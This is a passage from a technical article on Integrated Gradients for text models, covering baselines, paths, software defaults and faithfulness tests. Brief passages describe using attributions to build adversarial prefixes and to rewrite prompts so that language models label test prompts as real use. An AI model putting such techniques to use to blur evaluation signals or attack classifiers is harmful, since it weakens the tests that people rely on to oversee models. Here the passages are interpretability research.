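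The length does not hide such cancellation, but it is computed from individual entries that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees and let the next layer rotate them back, the model gives the same output for every text, and the signed sums stay the same. But the lengths become 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", which reverses their ranking. A ranking by the length of these vectors therefore depends partly on how the model happens to store its embeddings. The length of a plain gradient does not have this problem, since a rotation leaves it unchanged.

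Some users also normalise the scores. Captum's tutorial, for example, divides the signed sums by the Euclidean norm of the vector of all token scores. For "not good" this gives −0.95 and 0.32, which no longer add up to the change in the logit. A text with scores of −0.015 and 0.005 would end up with the same two numbers, although its words hardly affected the output. This is fine for colouring the words of one text, but it discards the overall size of the scores, which a detector might need to compare texts.

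*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) looks for words that trigger needlessly defensive answers from language models, and divides each word's score by its frequency in English. This lowers the rank of common words like "the". It also gives a word that is a thousand times rarer than another a thousandfold advantage, so a high rank may reflect the word's rarity more than the model's behavior.

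### What the software does by default

According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* and Seldon's documentation, both libraries default to 50 steps and a baseline of zero. Both also approximate the integral by default with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the sample points unevenly and weights them. In the "not good" example, this rule is exact even with a single point, while twenty equal steps with the formula from the 2017 paper give −1.575 and 0.425, which add up to −1.15 instead of −1. Its advantage over equal steps is smaller when the gradient jumps along the path, as it can in networks with ReLUs. Captum reports the gap between the summed scores and the change in output only on request, so a user who keeps the defaults can miss a poor approximation.

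The zero baseline is more likely to mislead. It can mean an embedding full of zeros or the embedding of the token with ID 0, which is usually a different vector. A token's ID is its place in the model's fixed list of tokens. Alibi attributes the output to the model's raw input unless the user names a layer, so for text the user has to pass the embedding layer. In Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, the default baseline then becomes a row of tokens with ID 0. These are padding tokens in that model, but the tutorial warns that this depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text and assigns the IDs. With a different tokenizer, the same code could start the path from another token without any error message.

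Published examples for BERT-type models also differ from each other. TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, includes an example that uses Captum but sets every baseline ID to 0, including those of the start and end markers.

| Example | Output | Baseline | Markers held fixed | Steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon, DistilBERT | Probability of the predicted class | Padding | Yes | 50 | Signed sum |
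| Captum, question answering | Highest position logit | Padding | Yes | 50 | Signed sum, then normalised |
| TextAttack, BERT | Class logit | ID 0 everywhere | No | 10 | Signed sum, then normalised |

Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for a sentiment classifier, uses 500 steps, fifty times as many as the TextAttack example. Knowing that someone used Integrated Gradients is therefore not enough to reproduce their word scores. A reader would also need to know at least the output, the baseline, the treatment of special tokens and the reduction.

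### Finding faults in text models

The early uses are now mainly of historical interest because they involved small models from 2017 to 2019. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict what kind of answer a question asks for. Phrases that hand-written rules already used, such as "how many" for a number, received high scores. So did "total number", which suggested a new rule. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, presumably because the model had picked up a coincidence in its training data.

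In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answered questions about images with 61.1% accuracy. Their baseline kept the image and emptied the question, so that only the question's words received scores. Words such as "what" and "how" often scored high, while informative nouns often scored close to zero. When they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical" in "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model still answered "very". This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, because the output stays the same when the meaning changes.

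They then deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. This result only partly reflects how the model uses question words, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no words at all. Much of its performance came from guessing a likely answer from the image.

A stronger test of the scores used prefixes that should not affect the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three prefixes from words with high attributions, such as "in not many words", and three from words with low attributions, such as "answer this for me". Both examples have four words, but accuracy fell to 32.5% with the first and only to 49.8% with the second. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with all three prefixes in a group, accuracy was 19% for the high-attribution group and 46.9% for the low-attribution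 group. The scores helped find words that could disrupt the model, although six hand-written prefixes are a small sample. An attacker with access to the gradients could use the scores in the same way.

Liu and Avci used attributions to repair a model. Their classifier of toxic comments gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" only 0.085, and Integrated Gradients assigned most of the first prediction to "gay". They retrained the classifier with a penalty on the attributions of identity terms:

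$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

Here $I$ is the set of identity terms in the text, $a_i$ is the attribution of term $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144.

A model penalised for high scores might learn to lower them without changing its behaviour, so its predictions are better evidence. On sentences made from templates with different identity terms, the penalty reduced a measure of how unevenly false positives were spread across the terms from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing all identity terms with one special token also removed the unevenness, but it lowered F1 on the original task from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752. The penalty increased training time from one minute to thirty, or to six with only ten steps along the path.

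Developers still use word scores to look for unwanted cues. Sobhy (2026), in *FrenchNews-7*, trained a classifier to sort French news articles into seven sections and checked whether it relied on signs of the publisher. On a sample of 199 articles, none of the lists of the ten highest-scoring tokens contained any. This is weak evidence by itself, because a cue could be spread over many tokens with modest scores. Sobhy also retrained the model with far fewer articles from *Le Monde*, the largest source, and F1 on unseen publishers hardly changed, from 0.799 to 0.802. This is more direct evidence that the model had not simply memorised that newspaper's style.

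Singh and Chaudhary applied the method to language models that labelled prompts as tests or as real use. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary then listed the tokens that pushed towards each label and had another language model use the list to rewrite 200 prompts. The label flipped from test to real use for 59.5% of the prompts in the smaller model and 48.0% in the larger one. This fits the attributions, but a rewrite changes much more than the listed tokens, so some flips may have other causes.

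Word scores can also fail to help a developer understand a prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows a comment that a classifier correctly labelled non-toxic with a probability of 0.997. The three highest-scoring words were "away", "war" and "to". It is hard to see why "war" should make a comment less toxic, and a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the problem is in the model or the attribution.

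Editing the text is a more direct check. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) start from cues that correlate with a label in the training data, rewrite texts to remove a cue while keeping the meaning, and measure how the prediction changes. Of ten cues in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six. In sentiment classification, they found no cue that the models relied on. A suspicious word such as "charles" could be checked the same way, by replacing it with other names and seeing whether the classifier still predicts a yes/no answer.

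## The choice of baseline and path

### Neutral baselines can disagree

Published examples for BERT-type classifiers use different baselines, and changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a word's score. The two-switch model of "not good" shows this. Its logit for "positive" is $f(a, b) = 2b - 3ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure the degree to which "not" and "good" are present, respectively. The logit is 0 both at the baseline (0, 0), where both words are absent, and at (0.5, 0), where "not" is half present and "good" is absent.

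On the straight path from (0.5, 0) to the input (1, 1), $a = 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$ and $b = \alpha$. The scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = 0.5 \int_0^1 -3\alpha \, d\alpha = -0.75, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 \big(2 - 3(0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha = -0.25$$

"Good" scores 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0) but −0.25 with (0.5, 0). More of "good" raises the logit only while $a$ is below two thirds. Two thirds of the path from (0, 0) lies in that region, compared with one third of the path from (0.5, 0).

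Every baseline without "good" has a logit of 0, whatever the value of $a$:

| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (⅓, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each pair of scores adds up to −1, so completeness does not help us choose. The baseline (1, 0) is the easiest to interpret because it represents the text "not", and the scores show the effect of adding "good". To measure what the whole phrase contributes, we would use (0, 0) instead. The choice of baseline depends on which comparison we want to make, and requiring a neutral output is not enough to determine it.

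Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. An output near zero is not enough on its own. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photo of a microscope can bring an image classifier's score for "elephant" to zero. If that photo were the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. A black image comes close to having no signal for an image classifier, but text has no obvious equivalent.

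### Candidates for an absent word

The usual candidates stand for different kinds of absence:

| Baseline | What it stands for | Did the model see it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A word without any content | Usually not |
| Padding token | A position with no word | Yes in some models, but BERT-type models normally ignore it |
| Mask token | A hidden word | Yes in BERT's general training, but usually not when it learns to classify |
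| Unknown token | A word outside the dictionary | Often in word-level models, rarely in BERT |
| Average embedding | A typical word | No |
| Many real texts | The range of texts in the data | Yes |

**Zero embedding.** Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a vector of zeros is not a valid input for a text model. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. But this argument considers only length, and Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that a zero vector could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning.

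Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared baselines in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, using classifiers whose important tokens they knew. They planted artificial tokens in part of the training data and made them determine the label. The classifiers then labelled new texts with planted tokens almost perfectly, while classifiers without this training performed at chance, so the planted tokens had to be the important ones. They ran nine tests, combining three datasets with three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if another is present, and a pair whose order matters. The table shows how many of the planted tokens Integrated Gradients ranked at the top, averaged over the nine tests, with scores computed from logits. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text token by token.

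| Baseline | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 88% | 44% |
| Padding token | 82% | 36% |
| Unknown token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) | 84% | 65% |

The zero embedding did best on the LSTM but much worse than the mask token on BERT. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so the small differences on the LSTM may be noise. The mask token's lead on BERT also depends on which model output is used, and its average fell to 46% with probabilities instead of logits.

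On BERT, the zero baseline produced exactly the same figures as gradient × input in all nine tests, for both logits and probabilities. Gradient × input multiplies each embedding by the gradient at the real input and needs no path. A likely reason for the match is that BERT rescales every token's vector to a standard size right after the embedding layer. If the path shrinks the vectors just before this step, the rescaling undoes the change, and the model receives the same input at every point except the baseline itself. The gradients along the path then cannot change the ranking of the words.

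What a model learns about the padding token depends on how it handles short texts. Liu and Avci padded short comments, and their classifier processed the padding tokens like any others. After they trained it to give "gay" an attribution of zero, the embedding closest to "gay" was that of the padding token. Padding therefore seems to have represented something like "no effect" in that classifier.

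BERT-type models normally skip padding. A path that starts from padding usually leaves the position visible, so the model has to process a token that it has only ever skipped. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could therefore lie arbitrarily close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training does change it. Either way, there is little reason to expect it to be neutral. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output for texts made only of padding and found values between 0.69 and 1.40, depending on length. With mask tokens, the output was 1.36 for a single token but below 0.1 for 25 tokens or more. This favours the mask token for longer texts, although the "not good" example shows that a neutral output guarantees little.

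During pretraining, BERT learned to use context to predict words hidden by mask tokens in ordinary sentences. Enguehard argues that this training should place the mask embedding about equally close to all words. But the path starts from a text made up entirely of mask tokens, which is much less like the text BERT was trained on.

Enguehard compared the padding and mask tokens as baselines for DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT on three datasets of film reviews (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). One measure was how far the probability of the predicted label fell when the 20% of words with the highest scores were deleted. For Integrated Gradients, the average fall was 19.4 percentage points with padding and 38.6 with the mask token, and it was larger with the mask token in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Gradient × input has no baseline, so it can serve as a check on the comparison. Its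 average fall was almost the same in both cases, at 8.6 points with padding and 8.5 with the mask token.

Enguehard also reports log-odds, a measure that replaces words with a blank token instead of deleting them. On this measure, even the score for gradient × input, which uses no baseline, changed between the two sets of results, from −0.654 to −0.291 for BERT on IMDB. The blank token, which acts as the measure's own baseline, probably changed along with the attribution baseline. The deletion results are therefore better evidence, and they clearly favour the mask token for BERT-type classifiers. GPT-type models have no mask token, so Enguehard suggests padding for them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros.

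In a word-level model, the unknown token stands in for any rare word, so it is a familiar input with little specific meaning. Bastings and colleagues tested it in LIME, a method that blanks out random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in output, but not as a baseline for Integrated Gradients on BERT. With 3,000 such variants per text, LIME found more planted tokens using the unknown token than using the mask token in seven of nine tests. The researchers suspect this is because the mask token does not appear while BERT is trained to classify.

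In a word-level model, this baseline has the same drawback as holding the unknown token fixed. If a misspelling turns a word into the unknown token, that word always gets an attribution score of zero.

Bastings and colleagues mention the average of all embeddings as a possible baseline but left it out of their comparison. The average represents a typical word, though it may not be close to the embedding of any actual word. It also depends on whether common words count more than rare ones, so users would have to report how they weighted them.

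### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of looking for one neutral text, a user can average the scores over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call their version expected gradients. It takes its baselines from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

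Expected Gradients draws a random training example $x'$ and a random point on the line from $x'$ to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and $x'$. The score is the average over many draws. Each draw needs one gradient rather than a full path, so 300 draws take about as much computation as 300 steps of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the training data. For a review, they would therefore explain why the model finds it more positive than the average review, which seems a sensible comparison. The comparison is harder to make for text because reviews differ in length, and words in the same position in two reviews have no particular relation to each other. The points along each path are also still mixtures of two embeddings.

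Averaging scores over several baselines and starting from the average of those baselines can give different scores. In the "not good" example, suppose the baselines are the texts "not", at (1, 0), and "good", at (0, 1). The word "good" scores −1 from the first baseline and 0 from the second, where its value does not change along the path. The average is −0.5, but starting from the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives "good" a score of −0.125.

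Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on synthetic data, using 18 measures that keep or remove features in different ways. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, mostly by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but the test treats the 18 measures as independent when they are variations on the same procedure. The result suggests a small advantage on that kind of data, but it is weak evidence of an advantage on text.

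The result also depends on which baselines are averaged. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes averaging as a way to keep any single baseline from dominating the scores, and gives random noise around the input as a common choice. These baselines are close to the input, so the scores describe how the model reacts to small changes. With baselines from the training data, the scores describe how the text differs from other texts. Even with averaging, the user still has to choose what to compare the text with.

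### Keeping the path near real words

Because the points between two embeddings correspond to no word, the model never had to handle them in training, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it treats language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore bend the path towards real words. For each word $w$ in the text, with baseline embedding $w'$, their method works as follows:

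1. Look up the words whose embeddings are closest to $w$.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the word that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step. The "max-count" version takes the word with the most numbers already between those of $w$ and $w'$.
3. Adjust the anchor so that all its numbers lie between those of $w$ and $w'$. Numbers that already do so stay the same. The others take the value of $w$, moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way towards $w'$, where $m$ is the number of steps.
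4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, search again around the anchor, and repeat until the path has $m$ points.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point, and add up the results.

Suppose $w$ is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the path has four steps and the anchor is (2, 2.5). The anchor's first number lies between 0 and 4, so it stays at 2. Its second number does not lie between 0 and 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The next point is (2, 1.5), whereas a straight path would go to (3, 1.5).

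Because this is still a path method, it keeps implementation invariance, sensitivity, linearity and completeness. It loses symmetry, since two interchangeable numbers in an embedding can change differently along the path. That matters little for text, where the symmetry axiom rarely applies. A more practical drawback is that whether a point lies "between" two others depends on the axes of the embedding space. Rotating the embeddings can therefore change the path and the word scores, but it doesn't change the signed sums of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

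Sanyal and Ren require every number to move in one direction because they consider this necessary for approximating the integral with a sum, but Enguehard shows that the approximation also works for paths that go back and forth. The counterexample by Lundstrom and colleagues is still a good reason for the requirement, because a feature that did not change gets a score when the path doubles back.

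Sanyal and Ren report that, with a padding baseline, their method did better than Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on IMDB, deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by the greedy version of their method lowered the predicted probability by 22.1 points, compared with 10.7 for Integrated Gradients. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where the straight path did better. People who ranked the explanations of 100 sentences preferred the new method to Integrated Gradients, but this only shows that they found its explanations more sensible.

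Whether closeness to real words caused the improvement is less clear. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT, these achieved about 90% of the gain in log-odds on IMDB and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren describe the link between log-odds and the path's distance from real words as weak. The correlation averaged 0.32 over the nine combinations and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, where a positive value means that closer paths did better.

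A bigger doubt comes from Enguehard's results, in which ordinary Integrated Gradients beat the discretized version on log-odds and deletion in all nine combinations when both methods started from the mask token. The bent path had mostly made up for a poor baseline. A user of a BERT-type model gains more from replacing the padding token with the mask token as the baseline than from changing the path, and the replacement requires no extra computation.

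*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* changes both the baseline and the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu worried that a path from anchor to anchor could stray far from the straight line, so their method first places equally spaced points on the line, then looks for an anchor near each point and adjusts it as before. It uses the mask token as the baseline. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, deleting the top-ranked words lowered the probability by 38.9 points, compared with 30.1 for the older discretized method and 24.8 for Integrated Gradients.

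This comparison mixes the effects of path and baseline. The SST-2 figures for Integrated Gradients are the same as those of Sanyal and Ren, who used padding as the baseline. Enguehard reports 44.5 points for ordinary Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline, on the same model and dataset. The straight path from the mask token has the higher figure in all six combinations that the two papers share. The samples of IMDB reviews differ, but the new path shows no clear benefit once the baseline is the same.

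Both discretized methods satisfy completeness in theory, but the sum can be a poor approximation of the integral. Adding steps does not help, because more anchors create a different and longer path. Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between existing points. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, this reduced their error from 4.9% to 1.9%, although log-odds became slightly worse. Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median error of 33% for Sanyal and Ren's method on the same model and dataset, perhaps because they used different settings. Their own method had median errors of 15 to 31% across all their experiments. Errors of this size are too large for a user who relies on the scores adding up.

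### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard has a different objection to the straight path. Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, so halfway along the path every word is a mixture, and the sentence as a whole may mean nothing or something quite different. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word and leaves the others as they are:

1. Replace word $i$ with the mask token and keep the rest of the text. Call this baseline $\bar{x}^i$.
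2. Apply Integrated Gradients along the straight line from $\bar{x}^i$ to the full text $x$, and add up the scores for word $i$.
3. Repeat this for every word, then divide all the scores by their overall length.

Before the division in the last step, completeness holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the change in the model's output from masking the word. The score therefore depends only on the two ends of the path, and two runs of the model are enough to compute it exactly, without gradients. Sequential Integrated Gradients is in effect a slow, approximate way to compute a perturbation-based attribution. Gradients are needed only to divide a word's score among the numbers in its embedding, and the method then adds those shares back together.

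In the "not good" example, removing "not" changes the logit from −1 to 2, so "not" scores −3. Removing "good" changes it from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1. The two scores add up to −4, but the logit of the whole text is only 1 lower than that of the empty text. Each score includes the full joint effect of the two words, whereas Integrated Gradients splits that effect between them.

The method keeps implementation invariance but loses completeness for the text as a whole. Enguehard writes that it also loses symmetry between words, and gives an example of two identical words that are interchangeable in the model. This seems to be a mistake. Masking either word gives the same output, so both words get the same score under the formula above.

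With the mask token, deleting the 20% of words that the sequential method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 41.3 points, compared with 38.6 for Integrated Gradients. The sequential method did better in seven of nine combinations. With padding, the drops were 39.3 and 19.4 points. The choice of token may matter so little to the sequential method because it changes only one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. These results support masking words one at a time, but they are little evidence for or against integrating gradients along a path.

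The computation time grows with the length of the text. For 2,000 IMDB reviews, the computation took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa on a single graphics card. Enguehard found that ten steps per word still gave better log-odds than ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same amount of computation (−1.14 against about −1.00 for BERT on SST-2). At ten steps per word, a text of 25 words needs 250 gradient computations, while masking each word in turn would take 26 runs of the model.

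The last two columns of the table show the average percentage-point fall in probability in Enguehard's deletion test. His experiments did not include the uniform version.

| Method | What moves | Scores add up to | Cost compared with Integrated Gradients | Padding | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | All words, in straight lines | Change in output for the whole text | 1 | 19.4 | 38.6 |
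| Discretized | All words, past nearby words | The same, in theory | About 2 times | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Uniform Discretized | All words, past words near the straight line | The same, in theory | About 6 times | – | – |
| Sequential | One word at a time | Effect of masking each word | Multiplied by the number of words | 39.3 | 41.3 |

### Path integration in large language models

All three variants still add up gradients along a path. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) question whether this is worthwhile for large language models, which predict the next token of a text. They compared path integration with a method they call Semantic Scope, which uses the length of the gradient at the real input. They concluded that path integration makes attributions worse and takes about twenty times as much computation.

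Liu and colleagues base their explanation on one example sentence. LLaMA-3.2, a language model from Meta, predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline and 20 steps, gives much more weight to the beginning of the text. When Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path, they found that those close to the baseline were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attribute this to the "attention sink", the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the start of a text, whatever it contains. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. This is a plausible account of how the path can go wrong, but one sentence can't show how often that happens.

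Their larger experiment, which is more informative, covers six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks with 1,000 passages each. The tasks are LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and German-to-English translation. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A larger fall means the method found more influential tokens.

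| Model | LAMBADA: Integrated Gradients | LAMBADA: gradient × input | LAMBADA: plain gradient | Translation: Integrated Gradients | Translation: gradient × input | Translation: plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
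| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than the plain gradient in seven of the twelve comparisons and better in the other five, which included all four with Qwen models. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, it did better than every other method in the experiment. These mixed results do not support a general claim that path integration worsens attributions.

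Comparing Integrated Gradients with gradient × input is a cleaner test of the path, because in this experiment they differ only in whether they use the average gradient along the path or the gradient at the real input. Averaging along the path made the result clearly worse in six cases, clearly better in one, and almost no different in the other five. On this evidence, the twentyfold increase in computation was rarely worthwhile, and the effect of the path depended heavily on the model.

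The size of the effect also depends on the test. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, the large gap for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA disappeared, with 0.81 for Integrated Gradients and 0.80 for the plain gradient, but the gaps for the LLaMA models remained. All these results use a zero baseline, and the worst distortions occurred near that baseline, so a path that starts from real text might do better.

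The prompt-rewriting experiment by Singh and Chaudhary suggests that the scores can still be useful in language models, but they did not test whether plain gradients would have worked just as well.

The planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues allow a similar comparison for classifiers. On the LSTM, gradient × input ranked 82% of the planted tokens at the top, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranked 88% there. On BERT, the figure was 44% for both methods. Ranking tokens by the length of the plain gradient put 98% at the top on BERT but only 61% on the LSTM. The extra gradients along the path helped a little on the LSTM, but on BERT the length of a single gradient worked far better than Integrated Gradients with any baseline they tried.

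## Whether the word scores are faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Bastings and colleagues show why faithfulness matters to developers by applying four attribution methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient ranked "eastwood" highest, gradient × input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients placed it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

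Plausibility does not show whether the word scores are faithful to the model. If the classifier relies on "eastwood", a faithful attribution gives the name a high score, even though many people would find that odd. An attribution that highlights "superb" looks sensible even if the classifier ignored that word.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a link between how faithful word scores are to the model and how well they match human judgment. They tested three language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which people had marked the decisive words. The overlap between the top-scoring words and the marked words had almost no correlation with the test of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value for each model). With about 400 examples per model, the researchers could easily have missed correlations below 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely.

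### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most tests of faithfulness remove words and measure how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues made two such measures standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words with the highest scores, for example the top 20%. The measures are

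$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words and $p(r)$ is the probability for the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should weaken without the important words. Sufficiency should be low, because those words should support the prediction by themselves.

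We can compute both for the two-switch model of "not good". If the logit for "negative" is always 0, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.73 for "not good" (where the logit for "positive" is −1), 0.12 for "good" (where it is 2) and 0.50 for "not" (where it is 0).

| Selected word | Full text | Without the word | Word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
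| "good" | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

"Not" is the better choice on both measures. The signed sums of Integrated Gradients also rank it first, with "not" scoring 1.5 towards the label "negative" and "good" scoring −0.5.

The measures can disagree when a text contains redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "superb and moving" a probability of 0.95, the same probability if only one of the adjectives is present, and 0.50 if neither is. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the probability, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for "and". But sufficiency is 0 for "superb" and 0.45 for "and".

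The mask token did better than padding in deletion tests that measured comprehensiveness for the top 20% of words. The strength of this evidence depends on whether deletion is a fair way to remove a word.

### What it means to remove a word

Deleting words usually produces an out-of-distribution input. A review reduced to "a film with a ending" is unlike the reviews in the training data, and the classifier's confidence may drop because the text is broken. Replacing the words avoids gaps, but the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best.

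Even in a linear model, which feature looks more important can depend on how we change the input. Let $F(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, with the input (1, 5). Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the first looks more important, because the output changes by 1.5 on average for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

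Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of 3 and 5, which match the first test. The plain gradient gives 3 and 1, which match the order in the second. Both describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions. For any linear model with weights $w_i$, Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i (x_i - x'_i)$$

This is exactly the drop in output when feature $i$ takes its baseline value. These scores will therefore always be perfect on a test that replaces features with the same baseline.

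The Deletion test replaces the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the model's output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a linear model, the methods that do best on this test depend on the replacement values. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are among the best when features are replaced with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are the best when features are replaced with uniform noise.

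They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, using a standard image classifier. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels. A related test, Insertion, starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. These rankings may therefore mainly reflect how quickly each method restores something that looks like a photo.

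None of the usual replacements removed the information in an image while keeping the image close to the training data. These experiments did not directly measure how large the problem is in text, where deleting a word shortens the input instead of leaving a grey patch. But the argument about linear models applies to any kind of input.

Basu and Chakraborty tested the problem on text. They keep the top 20% of tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts, leaving out words that indicate a label. They call the second option retrieval infill. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ its score after the edit and $s(\varnothing)$ its score for an empty text, the share of the prediction that survives is

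$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

This measure is a rescaled form of sufficiency. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of that difference. Infilling the other words instead gives 0.61, which preserves 39%.

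The win rate is the share of 50 random selections of equal size that the attribution beats on the same calculation. This comparison matters because removing most of a text nearly always affects the prediction. An attribution's win rate should at least exceed 50%, the level expected by chance.

They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDB, AG News and e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. One attribution method used attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each token, and the other used gradients. Some win rates barely depended on how they removed the tokens, while others changed completely:

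| Model, dataset and attribution | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

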